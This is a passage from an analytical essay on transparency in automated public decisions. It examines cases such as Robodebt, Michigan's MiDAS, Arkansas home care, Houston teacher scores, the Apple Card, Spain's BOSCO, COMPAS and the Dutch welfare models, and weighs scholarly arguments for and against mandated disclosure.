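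Secrecy about the law, and about what officials knew of it, probably prolonged Robodebt by years. The software was not a black box, and publishing its averaging formula would have changed little because critics already had it. If the government had published the 2014 legal advice or Carney's rulings, every recipient would have had the argument that eventually won in the Federal Court in 2019.

The government settled a class action in 2020 for A$1.2 billion. Most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. After the inquiry revealed how much officials had known, the victims' lawyers reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

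### Michigan's fraud system

The US state of Michigan made much the same mistake two years before Robodebt, and also accused claimants of fraud. Its unemployment agency started using a system called MiDAS in October 2013. MiDAS compared claims with employers' records, and where the two differed, it could find the claimant guilty of fraud without any staff member looking at the case.

The federal appeals court opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019) gives the claimants' account of the process. Employers reported earnings by the quarter. If a person had worked for part of a quarter and claimed benefits for the rest, MiDAS could treat her truthful report of no income for a week as a lie. The agency then sent her a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether she had intentionally given false information, but it did not tell her why she was under suspicion. It often put the questionnaire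 in an online account that she had stopped using when she found work. If she did not answer within ten days, the system recorded fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could leave her owing $5,000 before interest. It took the money from wages and tax refunds.

In a review completed in 2017, the agency re-examined its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS alone had decided 40,195 cases, and about 85% of those findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. Altogether, about 44,000 of some 63,000 fraud findings were wrong. (The often quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of part of the caseload.) The lower error rate in cases involving staff may reflect differences in the cases rather than staff correcting MiDAS's mistakes, and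 staff still confirmed thousands of false accusations.

The lack of an explanation did more damage in Michigan than in Australia. If the agency had told a claimant that it suspected her because an employer had reported $6,000 for the spring quarter, she could have replied that she started the job in May. When it asked only whether she had lied, she could do little more than say no. But even a perfect explanation would not have reached claimants who had abandoned the online accounts it was sent to. The agency also chose to treat silence as guilt, which turned a crude data check into tens of thousands of fraud findings. It could have kept the same check and avoided many of the accusations by requiring staff to speak to claimants first.

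The agency refunded about $21 million after its review. Claimants also sued for damages, and in 2022 Michigan's supreme court held in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could seek money from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, meaning fair notice and a hearing. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year.

### Home care in Arkansas

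Critics worked out Robodebt's calculation, but the Arkansas home-care system's was too complicated for anyone outside the agency to guess. Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and elderly people to wash, eat and get out of bed, so they can stay out of nursing homes. Until 2016, a nurse visited each person and used her own judgement to recommend how many hours of care they should get. The state's human services department then replaced that judgement with an algorithm. A nurse still asked more than 200 questions, but the algorithm used some of the answers to place the person in one of about 20 groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

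Colin Lecher's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (The Verge, 2018) describes the case of Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. After a new assessment, her care allowance fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. The nurse could see the result on her computer but could not tell Dobbs the reason for it and had no power to change it.

Because the department did not explain the grouping, recipients could not check which answers had counted or whether the software had applied the method correctly. Lawyers from Legal Aid of Arkansas sued and questioned the algorithm's designer and state officials under oath. They learned that the company that programmed the system for the state had used a version that did not properly account for diabetes. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which affected hundreds of people, in most cases reducing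 their hours. Recipients could not have found these errors by checking their own answers, because the answers were right and the errors were in the code.

Opacity delayed the discovery of these errors, which someone able to compare the software with the designer's specification would have found sooner. But the department's policy also contributed to the cuts. It had decided to give everyone in a group the same hours, so even correct code would have reduced care for many people whom nurses had judged to need more. An explanation would have shown these people that their cuts came from a policy they could dispute rather than an error that could be corrected.

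In 2016 a federal judge held in *Jacobs v. Gillespie* that notices from the Arkansas Department of Human Services did not adequately tell people why it was reducing their care. In a separate state case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the plaintiffs argued that the department had adopted the algorithm without properly telling the public. The official notice of the rule change had not explained that an algorithm would take over the allocation of hours. The state supreme court upheld temporary protection for the plaintiffs in 2017, and in May 2018 a trial judge barred the department from using the algorithm until it adopted the method lawfully, with public notice and a chance to comment. The judge did not have to decide whether the algorithm measured need well. Under the ruling, the department could have brought back the same algorithm after a proper consultation, in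 which recipients could have objected before it cut their hours.

### Teachers' scores in Houston

Unlike the lawyers in Arkansas, Houston's teachers could never find out what the software did, and their case depended on that fact. The city's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a statistical system from the software company SAS. EVAAS used pupils' earlier test results to estimate how much progress they should make, and attributed the difference between expected and actual progress to the teacher. A low score could contribute to a teacher's dismissal. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, so even the district did not have the code and could not recalculate a score.

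The teachers' union and several of its members sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge considered what a teacher would need to contest a score. Teachers received their own results and general information about the method, but not enough to repeat the calculation. The union's expert, who had limited access to the system during the lawsuit, could not replicate the scores either. If a score was wrong because someone had linked a pupil to the wrong teacher or because the code had a fault, the teacher had no way to prove it.

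Correcting an error was also difficult. EVAAS estimated the scores together, so changing one teacher's data could alter her colleagues' scores. The district had told teachers that it would not simply rerun the analysis when one of them reported a mistake. A Houston teacher who found a pupil wrongly included in her data could therefore have been left with the wrong score. In the earlier loan example, the lender could fix an error by correcting the refused applicant's record and applying the formula again.

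The judge allowed the union's due process claim to go to trial because teachers had no meaningful way to make sure that their scores were correct. He rejected its other main claims, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use rationally. He also did not order SAS to publish its code. He reasoned that if a public body wants to dismiss people on the basis of a secret formula, the remedy is to stop it from doing so and let the company keep the formula secret. The parties settled in October 2017, before trial. The district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss a teacher while they remained unverifiable, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

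The case is the best argument here for treating an explanation of decisions as a right in itself. It is weaker evidence that opacity caused harm, because nobody established how many scores were wrong. The secrecy that prevented teachers from checking their scores also prevented the court from learning whether SAS had calculated them correctly. The court did not find that the system was inaccurate, although lawyers sometimes cite the ruling as if it had.

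### Apple Card

Sometimes an unexplained decision turns out to be lawful. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Apple's customer service staff could not tell him why and, by his account, blamed the algorithm. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women.

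New York's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, investigated Goldman Sachs, which issued the Apple Card and set its credit limits. For its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state and examined individual complaints. It found no unlawful discrimination. Women and men with similar credit histories received similar results, and the bank could identify the factors behind the limits customers complained about, such as income, debts and missed payments.

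Spouses who share their money often have different credit histories. If a woman has spent for years on a card in her husband's name, for which he was legally responsible, a lender has less evidence of how she handles her own debt. The bank assessed each spouse separately, although the couples thought of their money as a single household budget. The regulator criticised Goldman and Apple for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, and noted that they had since taken steps to improve both.

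With a clear explanation, Hansson's wife could have checked whether the bank's information about her was correct and learned that borrowing in her own name would help. The bank would probably have avoided some of the suspicion as well. An explanation would not have entitled her to a higher limit, and the regulator's finding gives no reason to think the bank had treated her unlawfully. US law already makes lenders give reasons to people they refuse, but she had been approved, with a low limit.

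As with Amazon's recruiting tool, only results for many people could settle the charge of sex discrimination, and the regulator had those results. Its finding covered only existing law, under which lenders may use credit histories even though these can reproduce older patterns in how married couples divided their money. Explaining one person's credit limit does not settle whether lenders should use them.

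## What outsiders found when they inspected a system

New York's financial regulator could settle the Apple Card complaint because it had the power to demand the bank's data. Journalists, researchers and campaigners rarely have that power. They may see only a system's results, or they may also obtain its documentation, the data behind it or the model itself. What they can find out depends on their access, although in one well-known dispute even complete access would not have settled the main question.

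### Spain's energy subsidy checker

Spain's energy ministry built BOSCO, a program that decides who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for people on low incomes, pensioners, large families and some others. An electricity company enters an applicant's details, and BOSCO reports that the applicant qualifies, does not qualify, or could not be checked. It gives a reason only when it cannot check an applicant, so people it rejects are not told why, according to the Spanish Supreme Court's judgment on the program, *Sentencia 1119/2025, de 11 de septiembre de 2025* (2025).

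The first sign of a fault in BOSCO came from people it had refused. Civio, a non-profit organisation in Madrid, had built a website with Spain's competition regulator to help people apply for the discount. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) recounts that dozens of wrongly rejected applicants then telephoned. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* gives the example of a retired widow who had applied on the ground of low income. Her income was too high, but BOSCO rejected her without considering whether she qualified as a pensioner.

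In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code. Civio received a description of what the program does and a set of test cases showing how it should respond to different kinds of applicant. Civio says these documents confirmed that the software was turning down eligible people, and that it worked with officials to fix the faults it had found. In court, Civio also alleged that BOSCO demanded that large families give a form of consent the law did not require.

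The judge who first heard the case thought the same documents were enough to see whether BOSCO worked correctly, and dismissed the claim of errors as unfounded. The Supreme Court later described the errors as Civio's allegations. The allegations are plausible, since they came from applicants' complaints as well as the documents, but nobody has a reliable count of the people affected. AlgorithmWatch reported that BOSCO had rejected more than half a million people and approved about 1.5 million by the end of 2018, while an estimated 4.5 million were eligible. Civio's figures were 1.1 million recipients and 5.5 million eligible people. Neither set of figures measures BOSCO's mistakes, because many eligible people never applied and some of those rejected did not qualify.

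A specification can be correct while the program built from it is wrong. Suppose BOSCO's specification correctly lists low income and pensioner status as separate grounds for the discount, but the code checks income first and stops if it is too high. Anyone reading the specification would conclude that the widow should get the discount, and only the code would show why she did not. The lawyers in Arkansas found errors of this kind in the home-care software, which departed from its designer's method.

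The government argued that the code was its intellectual property and that attackers could use it to reach databases with records of applicants' taxes, disabilities or history of domestic violence. Two courts accepted this. The Tribunal Supremo overruled them on 11 September 2025 and ordered the government to give Civio the code. It reasoned that a description of the program's functions could not show exactly whether its instructions matched the law. It also gave weight to the fact that applicants were refused without reasons and to the "multiplier effect" of an automated error, which recurs in every similar case, and noted that no independent authority checks such programs. The court accepted that security was a genuine concern but found that the lower courts had not weighed it against the public's interest in checking the program. It added that outside scrutiny can help find security weaknesses.

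The ruling does not necessarily make the code public. The court suggested that the government could protect its interests by forbidding Civio to pass the code on or by requiring confidentiality. AlgorithmWatch describes a German case with stricter conditions, in which a man who had asked for the code of an auditing tool had to read it on a screen at a ministry. *The social value of the freedom to study source code*, a commentary by the European free-software group FSFE, points out that the precedent also applies only in Spain.

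By the end of 2025 the government had still not handed over the code, and Civio made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. Civio's public file on the case, *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, recorded no delivery as of August 2026. As a result, there are no published findings from the code, and whether BOSCO contains further errors is still unknown.

Even prompt delivery of the code would not have given the widow her discount. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*, a legal commentary, explains that the case concerned access to information, and that people who want to reverse a refusal must use the procedures for consumer complaints. To do that, she mainly needed an explanation of the decision. If BOSCO had reported that her income was too high, she could have replied that she was a pensioner. Civio needed the code to look for errors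 affecting people who had not complained.

### COMPAS in the Wisconsin Supreme Court

Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man, asked for similar information about COMPAS, the commercial reoffending score whose vendor keeps the calculation secret, but lost his case. Prosecutors charged him in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included high-risk COMPAS scores, which the judge mentioned when sentencing him to six years in prison.

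In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of his COMPAS score without knowing how the company had calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument. The score rested on his criminal record and his own answers to a questionnaire, and he could check both. The trial judge had also said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS. The justices let courts keep using the tool, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

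The Wisconsin Supreme Court also required a written warning with every COMPAS report given to a sentencing judge. The warning had to say that the company kept the weighting of the factors secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had asked whether it rated too many minority offenders as high risk. It also had to say that the tool needed to be kept up to date and that its makers had not designed it for sentencing.

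These warnings give system-level information that is hard to apply to a particular case. A judge who reads that a score may be biased still does not know whether this defendant's score is too high, or by how much. A 2017 Harvard Law Review comment on the case made this criticism and doubted that the warnings would make judges more sceptical. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem.

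Loomis could have found a wrong entry by checking his answers, but he could not have learned whether the formula gave that entry a sensible weight. But the trial judge said the score made no difference, so the case does not establish that secrecy lengthened Loomis's sentence.

### ProPublica's analysis and the developer's reply

In May 2016, two months before the Loomis ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, which tested COMPAS without needing its formula. Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues used a public records request to obtain the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. They matched more than 7,000 of these people with court records to see who was charged with a new crime within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

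Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white defendants as low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

The developer, Northpointe, replied in July 2016 with a report by William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan. They found that 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants whom COMPAS had rated as higher risk went on to reoffend. A higher score therefore meant much the same for both groups, which is what a judge reading the score would want, and the company concluded that the tool was fair.

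Both sides used the same data and calculated their percentages correctly, which outside researchers could confirm because ProPublica had published the data and its method. The two sides disagreed about which percentages should be equal.

### Why more disclosure could not settle the dispute

A hypothetical tool shows why the two sets of percentages conflict. It assesses two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group 50% will reoffend, and in the second 30% will. In each group, the tool flags 70% of the people who will reoffend, and 70% of the people it flags will reoffend.

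| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| People who do not | 500 | 700 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 0.7 × 500 = 350 | 0.7 × 300 = 210 |
| All people flagged | 350 ÷ 0.7 = 500 | 210 ÷ 0.7 = 300 |
| People wrongly flagged | 500 − 350 = 150 | 300 − 210 = 90 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 150 ÷ 500 = 30% | 90 ÷ 700 ≈ 13% |

The tool catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and the same share of its flags are correct in each. But a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged if she belongs to the first group. That group has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more of its members and therefore wrongly flags more of them. It also has fewer non-reoffenders, so those wrong flags are spread over fewer people.

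The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general rule in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017):

FPR = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool does not flag, so 1 − FNR is the share it does flag.

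The formula follows from the steps in the table. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV wrong ones, so multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that number by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate. The rate is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.30 for the first group and 0.3 ÷ 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.13 for the second.

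If two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that makes mistakes cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in both. Its developer can make the false positive rates equal, but only by giving up equality somewhere else:

- The tool could wrongly flag 30% of non-reoffenders in the second group too, which is 210 people. If it still caught 210 reoffenders, only half of its flags in that group would be right, compared with 70% in the first.
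- It could reduce wrong flags in the first group to 13% of non-reoffenders, or about 64 people. To keep 70% of its flags right, it could then flag only 150 of the group's 500 reoffenders. It would catch 30% of them, compared with 70% in the second group.

The Broward County figures fit the formula. By ProPublica's measure, about 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. With these rates and the other percentages from the dispute, the formula gives false positive rates of about 44% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, which match ProPublica's apart from rounding. The gap is wider than in the invented example because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black reoffenders (72%) than of the white ones (52%).

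Publishing Northpointe's formula would not have changed these percentages. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care about her chance of being wrongly flagged, while a judge has reason to care whether a flag is reliable. Which matters more is a moral and political question, and the answer depends partly on whether a flag leads to prison or an offer of help.

ProPublica's measure of reoffending is also open to dispute. It counted new charges, because undetected crimes can't be observed. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, the data exaggerate how much more often Black defendants reoffend. Inspecting the source code would not show how often police miss a crime.

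More disclosure could have answered other questions about COMPAS. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple formula using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, with 67% of predictions correct against 65%. The company, by then renamed Equivant, replied that its risk score used only six inputs and that most of the 137 questions assessed needs such as treatment. Outsiders need the formula to check this. If it is true and 1% of entries contain typing errors, about 6% of scores would be affected, compared with about 75% if all 137 answers counted.

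### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues had much more information for *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019) than the list of scores and court records that began the COMPAS dispute. They studied a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care, such as more nursing support and help with appointments. A large teaching hospital gave them its patients' scores, the data used to calculate them, and medical records and bills showing what happened afterwards. The researchers also knew exactly what the algorithm was built to predict.

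The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients and found that Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the top-3% cutoff, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Test results such as blood pressure and blood sugar showed the same pattern, so the difference did not depend on how doctors had recorded diagnoses.

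This happened because the algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost in the following year, and the hospital treated that as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. A sick person who rarely saw a doctor had low costs and so received a low score.

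A test of the algorithm's cost predictions would have missed the bias, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. The algorithm worked as its developer had designed it to, and it did not use race as an input. To see the bias, the researchers had to compare the scores with information about illness from the hospital's own records.

An explanation of an individual decision probably wouldn't have revealed the bias either. The hospital could have accurately told a Black patient that her score was low because her past medical costs were low. She might have realised that this was a poor reason to deny her extra care, but, like an applicant to Amazon, she would have seen only her own result. A published statement that the algorithm predicted cost would have been more useful. A health researcher could have seen the risk in that, but would still have needed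 the records to measure the bias.

The researchers contacted the developer, which found the same bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Together they tried predicting a combination of cost and health instead, which reduced the bias by 84%, measured by the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients with the same scores as white patients. In a separate simulation, the researchers selected patients so that Black and white people at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically put forward for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The study does not show how many patients' health suffered, because it measured who was chosen and not what would have happened to those left out.

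### Rotterdam's welfare model

The city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud or mistakes. The model gave each person a risk score, and people with high scores might have to explain their bank statements and living arrangements to an investigator. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and the data behind it, and published their findings in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

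Many public bodies refused to disclose similar systems to the reporters, but Rotterdam released far more than usual. With a working copy of the model, the reporters could invent a welfare recipient, change one fact about her and see how her score changed, without needing a suitable pair of real people to compare. Being a woman, having children and speaking poor Dutch could all raise the score.

The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, neighbourhood and caseworkers' opinions of how the person behaved or looked. The developers had simplified some of this information until it lost its meaning. For example, the model could register only whether a caseworker had written a comment, so praise and criticism counted the same. A resident could not have learned this from an accurate list of the inputs.

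Even the complete model was hard to read. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which applied a series of yes-or-no tests and then raised or lowered the score. The tests interacted, so a fact that raised one person's score could lower another's. The reporters learned how the model scored people by running it many times, and they would have had to do this even if they had understood every line of its code.

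With the access they had, the reporters could not establish how often the model was wrong about the city's welfare recipients as a whole. Its training data covered 12,707 people the city had already investigated. They were not a random sample, and there was no way to know what an investigator would have found about everyone else. The reporters could show that the model treated people differently for questionable reasons, but not how many people it had wrongly sent to an investigator.

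The journalists' report also came after the city had stopped using the model. In 2021 Rotterdam's own audit office, which had access from inside the government, warned in *Gekleurde technologie* ("Coloured technology") that the city's use of algorithms could lead to biased results. The model was still in use at the time, and the city suspended it later that year. The journalists later gave the public a much fuller account of the model.

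### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes by testing its model openly before relying on it. The city wanted the model, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications for review if they might contain errors or fraud. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), by Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun, describes the project in an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

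The developers used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. They left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model that adds up a visible contribution from each characteristic, so a caseworker could see why it had flagged an application. The city commissioned outside reviews, consulted a council that represents welfare recipients, and let the journalists examine its test results.

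In the first bias test, the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others, although it did not use nationality. The developers reduced the difference by changing how much weight the model gave to different people in its training data. In 2023 the city ran a pilot on about 1,600 real applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation, and it would have led to more investigations than before. The city dropped the model in late 2023.

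The second result may partly reflect the small size of the pilot. If the model had flagged one application in ten and half of those flags had been wrong, the city would have had only 80 wrong flags to use in comparing men with women and one nationality with another. A few unusual cases could change such a comparison. But the city could not responsibly have assumed that the bias was due to chance, and the model's poor performance was a reason to abandon it anyway.

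Openness made the model easier to stop, because the city had said publicly that it should be fair and work better than caseworkers, so everyone could see that it had failed. Tests exposed the bias before the city had begun to rely on the model, unlike in Rotterdam and the US hospitals. The city also disclosed the failure, which it could have kept quiet, so other governments can learn from it.

Openness did not make the model fair or accurate. Everyone involved could see how each characteristic affected the score, but the bias in the pilot still surprised them, because it depended on who applied as well as on the calculation. The city also had to decide which kind of unfairness to correct, and correcting the first difference it found did not prevent others. Dropping the model left the selection of applications to caseworkers, who can be biased too.

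Openness also did not give welfare recipients control over the project. Members of the council that represented them objected before the pilot began. They feared discrimination and asked why the city was putting so much effort into looking for fraud among people who needed help. The city listened to them and went ahead with the pilot. Its bias tests could address the fear of discrimination, but not the objection to the focus on fraud, which would apply even to a model that made no mistakes.

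## Arguments for requiring transparency and arguments that it falls short

Welfare recipients in Amsterdam could learn a great deal about Smart Check, the city's fraud-detection model, but still could not stop its trial. Whether that counts against transparency depends on what transparency is meant to achieve. Its supporters make at least five different claims for it, and evidence against one may not weaken the others.

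### What transparency is supposed to do

The most familiar argument for requiring transparency is that it exposes errors. Researchers found the bias in the US hospitals' algorithm because a hospital let them see scores, bills and medical records together. Cofone and Strandburg add that an organisation required to report on its system must first examine it, so it may find faults before anyone else does.

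Transparency may also deter misconduct, because people who expect scrutiny take more care. This can work even if nobody reads the disclosure, as long as an organisation thinks somebody might. Deterrence is hard to measure because researchers can't count the people who would have been harmed by a biased model that a company decided not to build.

Disclosure enables contestation too. The Houston teachers could not properly dispute their scores while the calculation was secret.

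Disclosure can help people choose well when they have alternatives. *Governance by Transparency*, the opening chapter of *Full Disclosure* (2007) by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, describes US government ratings of how easily different cars roll over. In 2005 Congress required these ratings to appear on new-car stickers in showrooms, where buyers would see them while deciding. This argument applies poorly to most people whom an AI system assesses because, like a benefits claimant in Michigan, they cannot go elsewhere.

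Finally, some people think that organisations owe people an explanation of decisions about them, whatever effect the explanation has. Even if a lender's software never made a mistake, many people would say that a refused applicant deserves to hear why. Courts call a related idea due process.

The Knight Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* makes a political version of this argument, that citizens cannot control a government without knowing which systems it uses. The US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 lets anyone ask for federal records without giving a reason, but it covers only records that an agency controls, and it exempts trade secrets. In one survey, private companies had supplied or helped develop nearly half of 157 federal uses of AI, so much of the relevant information may fall outside the law. The essay suggests that governments should consider a supplier's openness as well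 as its price.

No experiment could refute the claim that people deserve reasons, but that claim is not evidence that giving reasons prevents harm. An organisation also shows people little respect by sending them an explanation they cannot understand.

### Seeing a system without controlling it

Ananny and Crawford, in *Seeing without knowing* (2016), question the assumption that seeing a system lets people understand and then govern it. They argue that much of what matters lies outside the software, in the people and institutions around it. They therefore want to hold systems accountable by examining how these connect with the software, as well as the program itself. In the Dutch benefits scandal, someone who looked only inside the risk model would have missed the "all or nothing" rule that ruined families.

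Smith (2025), in *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems*, similarly argues that an agency can explain an individual decision, such as refusing someone a benefit, without revealing a bias in the data or the influence of the company that supplied the software. Responsibility may also be spread among so many officials and contractors that nobody clearly has to answer for the result.

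Busuioc and colleagues reply that critics blame transparency for failing to do what it was never meant to do. Disclosure gives courts, parliaments and the press information they can act on, and if they do nothing with it, the fault is theirs. Few citizens can hold a government to account alone, but journalists, lawyers and researchers can raise the alarm on their behalf. *Transparent to whom* likewise concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience.

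Robodebt supports both sides. Within months, critics understood how it calculated debts, yet the government kept using it for about three more years. The critics had to know about the averaging to object to it, but that knowledge did not give them the power to stop it. The argument that people need disclosure in order to object therefore gives little support to a law that requires disclosure without giving anyone the means to act on it.

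Busuioc and colleagues distinguish releasing documents from explaining them. An organisation that writes an explanation decides what to leave out, and outsiders may have no way to check the explanation. Raw records are harder to manipulate but also harder to read.

### Notices that people do not use

A central objection in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) is that disclosures are hard to read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred laws in California, Michigan and Illinois that require businesses, doctors and others to give people information. They surveyed existing studies of such rules and concluded that the rules generally fail.

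For a disclosure rule to succeed, lawmakers must pick the right information, organisations must assemble and present it honestly, and recipients must read it, understand it and use it to decide. Even short notices add up, and few people have time to read them all. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the 50 different disclosure forms for US federal home loans. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also argue that disclosure rules can do harm by taking the place of better regulation. In his 2014 summary of their later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, Ben-Shahar says disclosure "cannot be fixed".

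They criticize the standard notice, which contains whatever a lawmaker thinks everybody needs, but they accept that information sometimes helps people decide. A banner saying that a website uses AI is a standard notice. A letter explaining why a woman has lost her benefit concerns her own case and reaches her when she has a reason to read it, so their evidence may apply less to explanations of decisions. But they count informed consent among the failures, even though a patient about to have surgery also has a strong reason to pay attention.

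Three years earlier, Fung and colleagues had studied 18 disclosure policies and also found that many were ineffective or made things worse. But they thought better design could help. They argued that the information must be accurate, meet ordinary people's needs and keep up with organisations' attempts to find loopholes. Their Transparency Policy Project adds that the information must become part of people's routine decisions, and that organisations must change their behaviour in response. It warns that disclosure may fail if people have no real alternatives. The rollover sticker meets these conditions fairly well, since buyers see it when they are deciding and can choose another car. But a job applicant who learns that software will score her often has no comparable job to apply for instead.

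Other critics of Ben-Shahar and Schneider object to the conclusions the two draw from the failures. According to a review of their book in The Regulatory Review, weak disclosure is a symptom of a society that has failed to regulate its markets. *Disclosure as Distribution* points out that mandated disclosure can count as a success if its purpose is to respect people's autonomy or dignity. Neither argument offers a way to get people to read notices. The first gives a reason to add stronger rules, and the second matters only to someone who accepts that purpose.

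### Whether AI faces a higher standard than people

John Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), worry that some proposals demand more transparency from AI than anyone could get from a person doing the same work. A judge can give reasons for a sentence, but people are often wrong about what influenced them, and nobody expects a judge to describe what happened in her brain. Zerilli and colleagues would ask for the kind of justification that people give one another, in terms of aims and beliefs, without insisting on an account of a model's inner workings.

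The comparison is a useful warning against idealising the past. Before Arkansas adopted its home-care algorithm, recipients depended on a nurse's judgement, which they could not inspect either. But a nurse who misunderstood cerebral palsy would have harmed only her own patients, while the mistake in the software affected hundreds of people across the state. Recipients could also have asked the nurse to reconsider, but asking was pointless once the algorithm set their hours of care.

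Software can also undergo tests that a person cannot. The reporters who obtained Rotterdam's fraud model could change one fact about an invented person and run the model again. A caseworker cannot forget an applicant and judge her afresh with a different sex, but that is no reason to skip the test for software. So even if a person affected by AI deserves the same kind of reasons as anybody else, there is a good case for testing the system more strictly than the people it replaces.

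### Gaming and trade secrets

Organisations often defend secrecy by saying that people would game a disclosed system or that competitors would copy it. Cofone and Strandburg doubt that organisations should decide whether these fears justify secrecy. They describe a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the agent) acts for another (the principal) but knows more and has interests of its own. The public relies on agencies, banks and employers to decide fairly, but cannot easily see how much effort they put in. An organisation that has bought a cheap, inaccurate system benefits from hiding it, and can present the risk of gaming as a respectable reason for doing so.

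Gaming means getting a better result than one deserves. According to Cofone and Strandburg, disclosure creates a serious risk of it only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system relies on an imperfect sign of what it is supposed to measure.
- People can change that sign.
- The change is cheap enough to be worth making.
- The change does not make them more deserving.

A lender can disclose that age counts without inviting gaming, because applicants cannot change their age. It can also disclose that paying bills on time counts, because an applicant who starts doing so to please the lender becomes a better customer.

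Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. It could look for applicants who have volunteered ten hours a week for five years. It could safely publish this rule, because hardly anyone would do so much unpaid work just to get the job. If it looked for a single ten-hour stint instead, people could easily game the rule, but the rule would be a poor measure of devotion even if it stayed secret.

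But some accurate signs can stop working once people learn about them. If the police identify gang members by watching a hideout, for example, the gang can move when it finds out. Cofone and Strandburg also cite research on Uber drivers who organised online to exploit the company's software.

Trade secrecy is supposed to encourage innovation by letting a company recover its costs before rivals copy its work. This argument is weak when a government has already paid for a system's development. Secrecy can also last longer for a scoring system than for an ordinary product, because a rival can buy a machine and take it apart but cannot collect the scores of thousands of applicants. Buyers may also be unable to judge the system's quality, so a company can profit from secrecy even when its system is bad.

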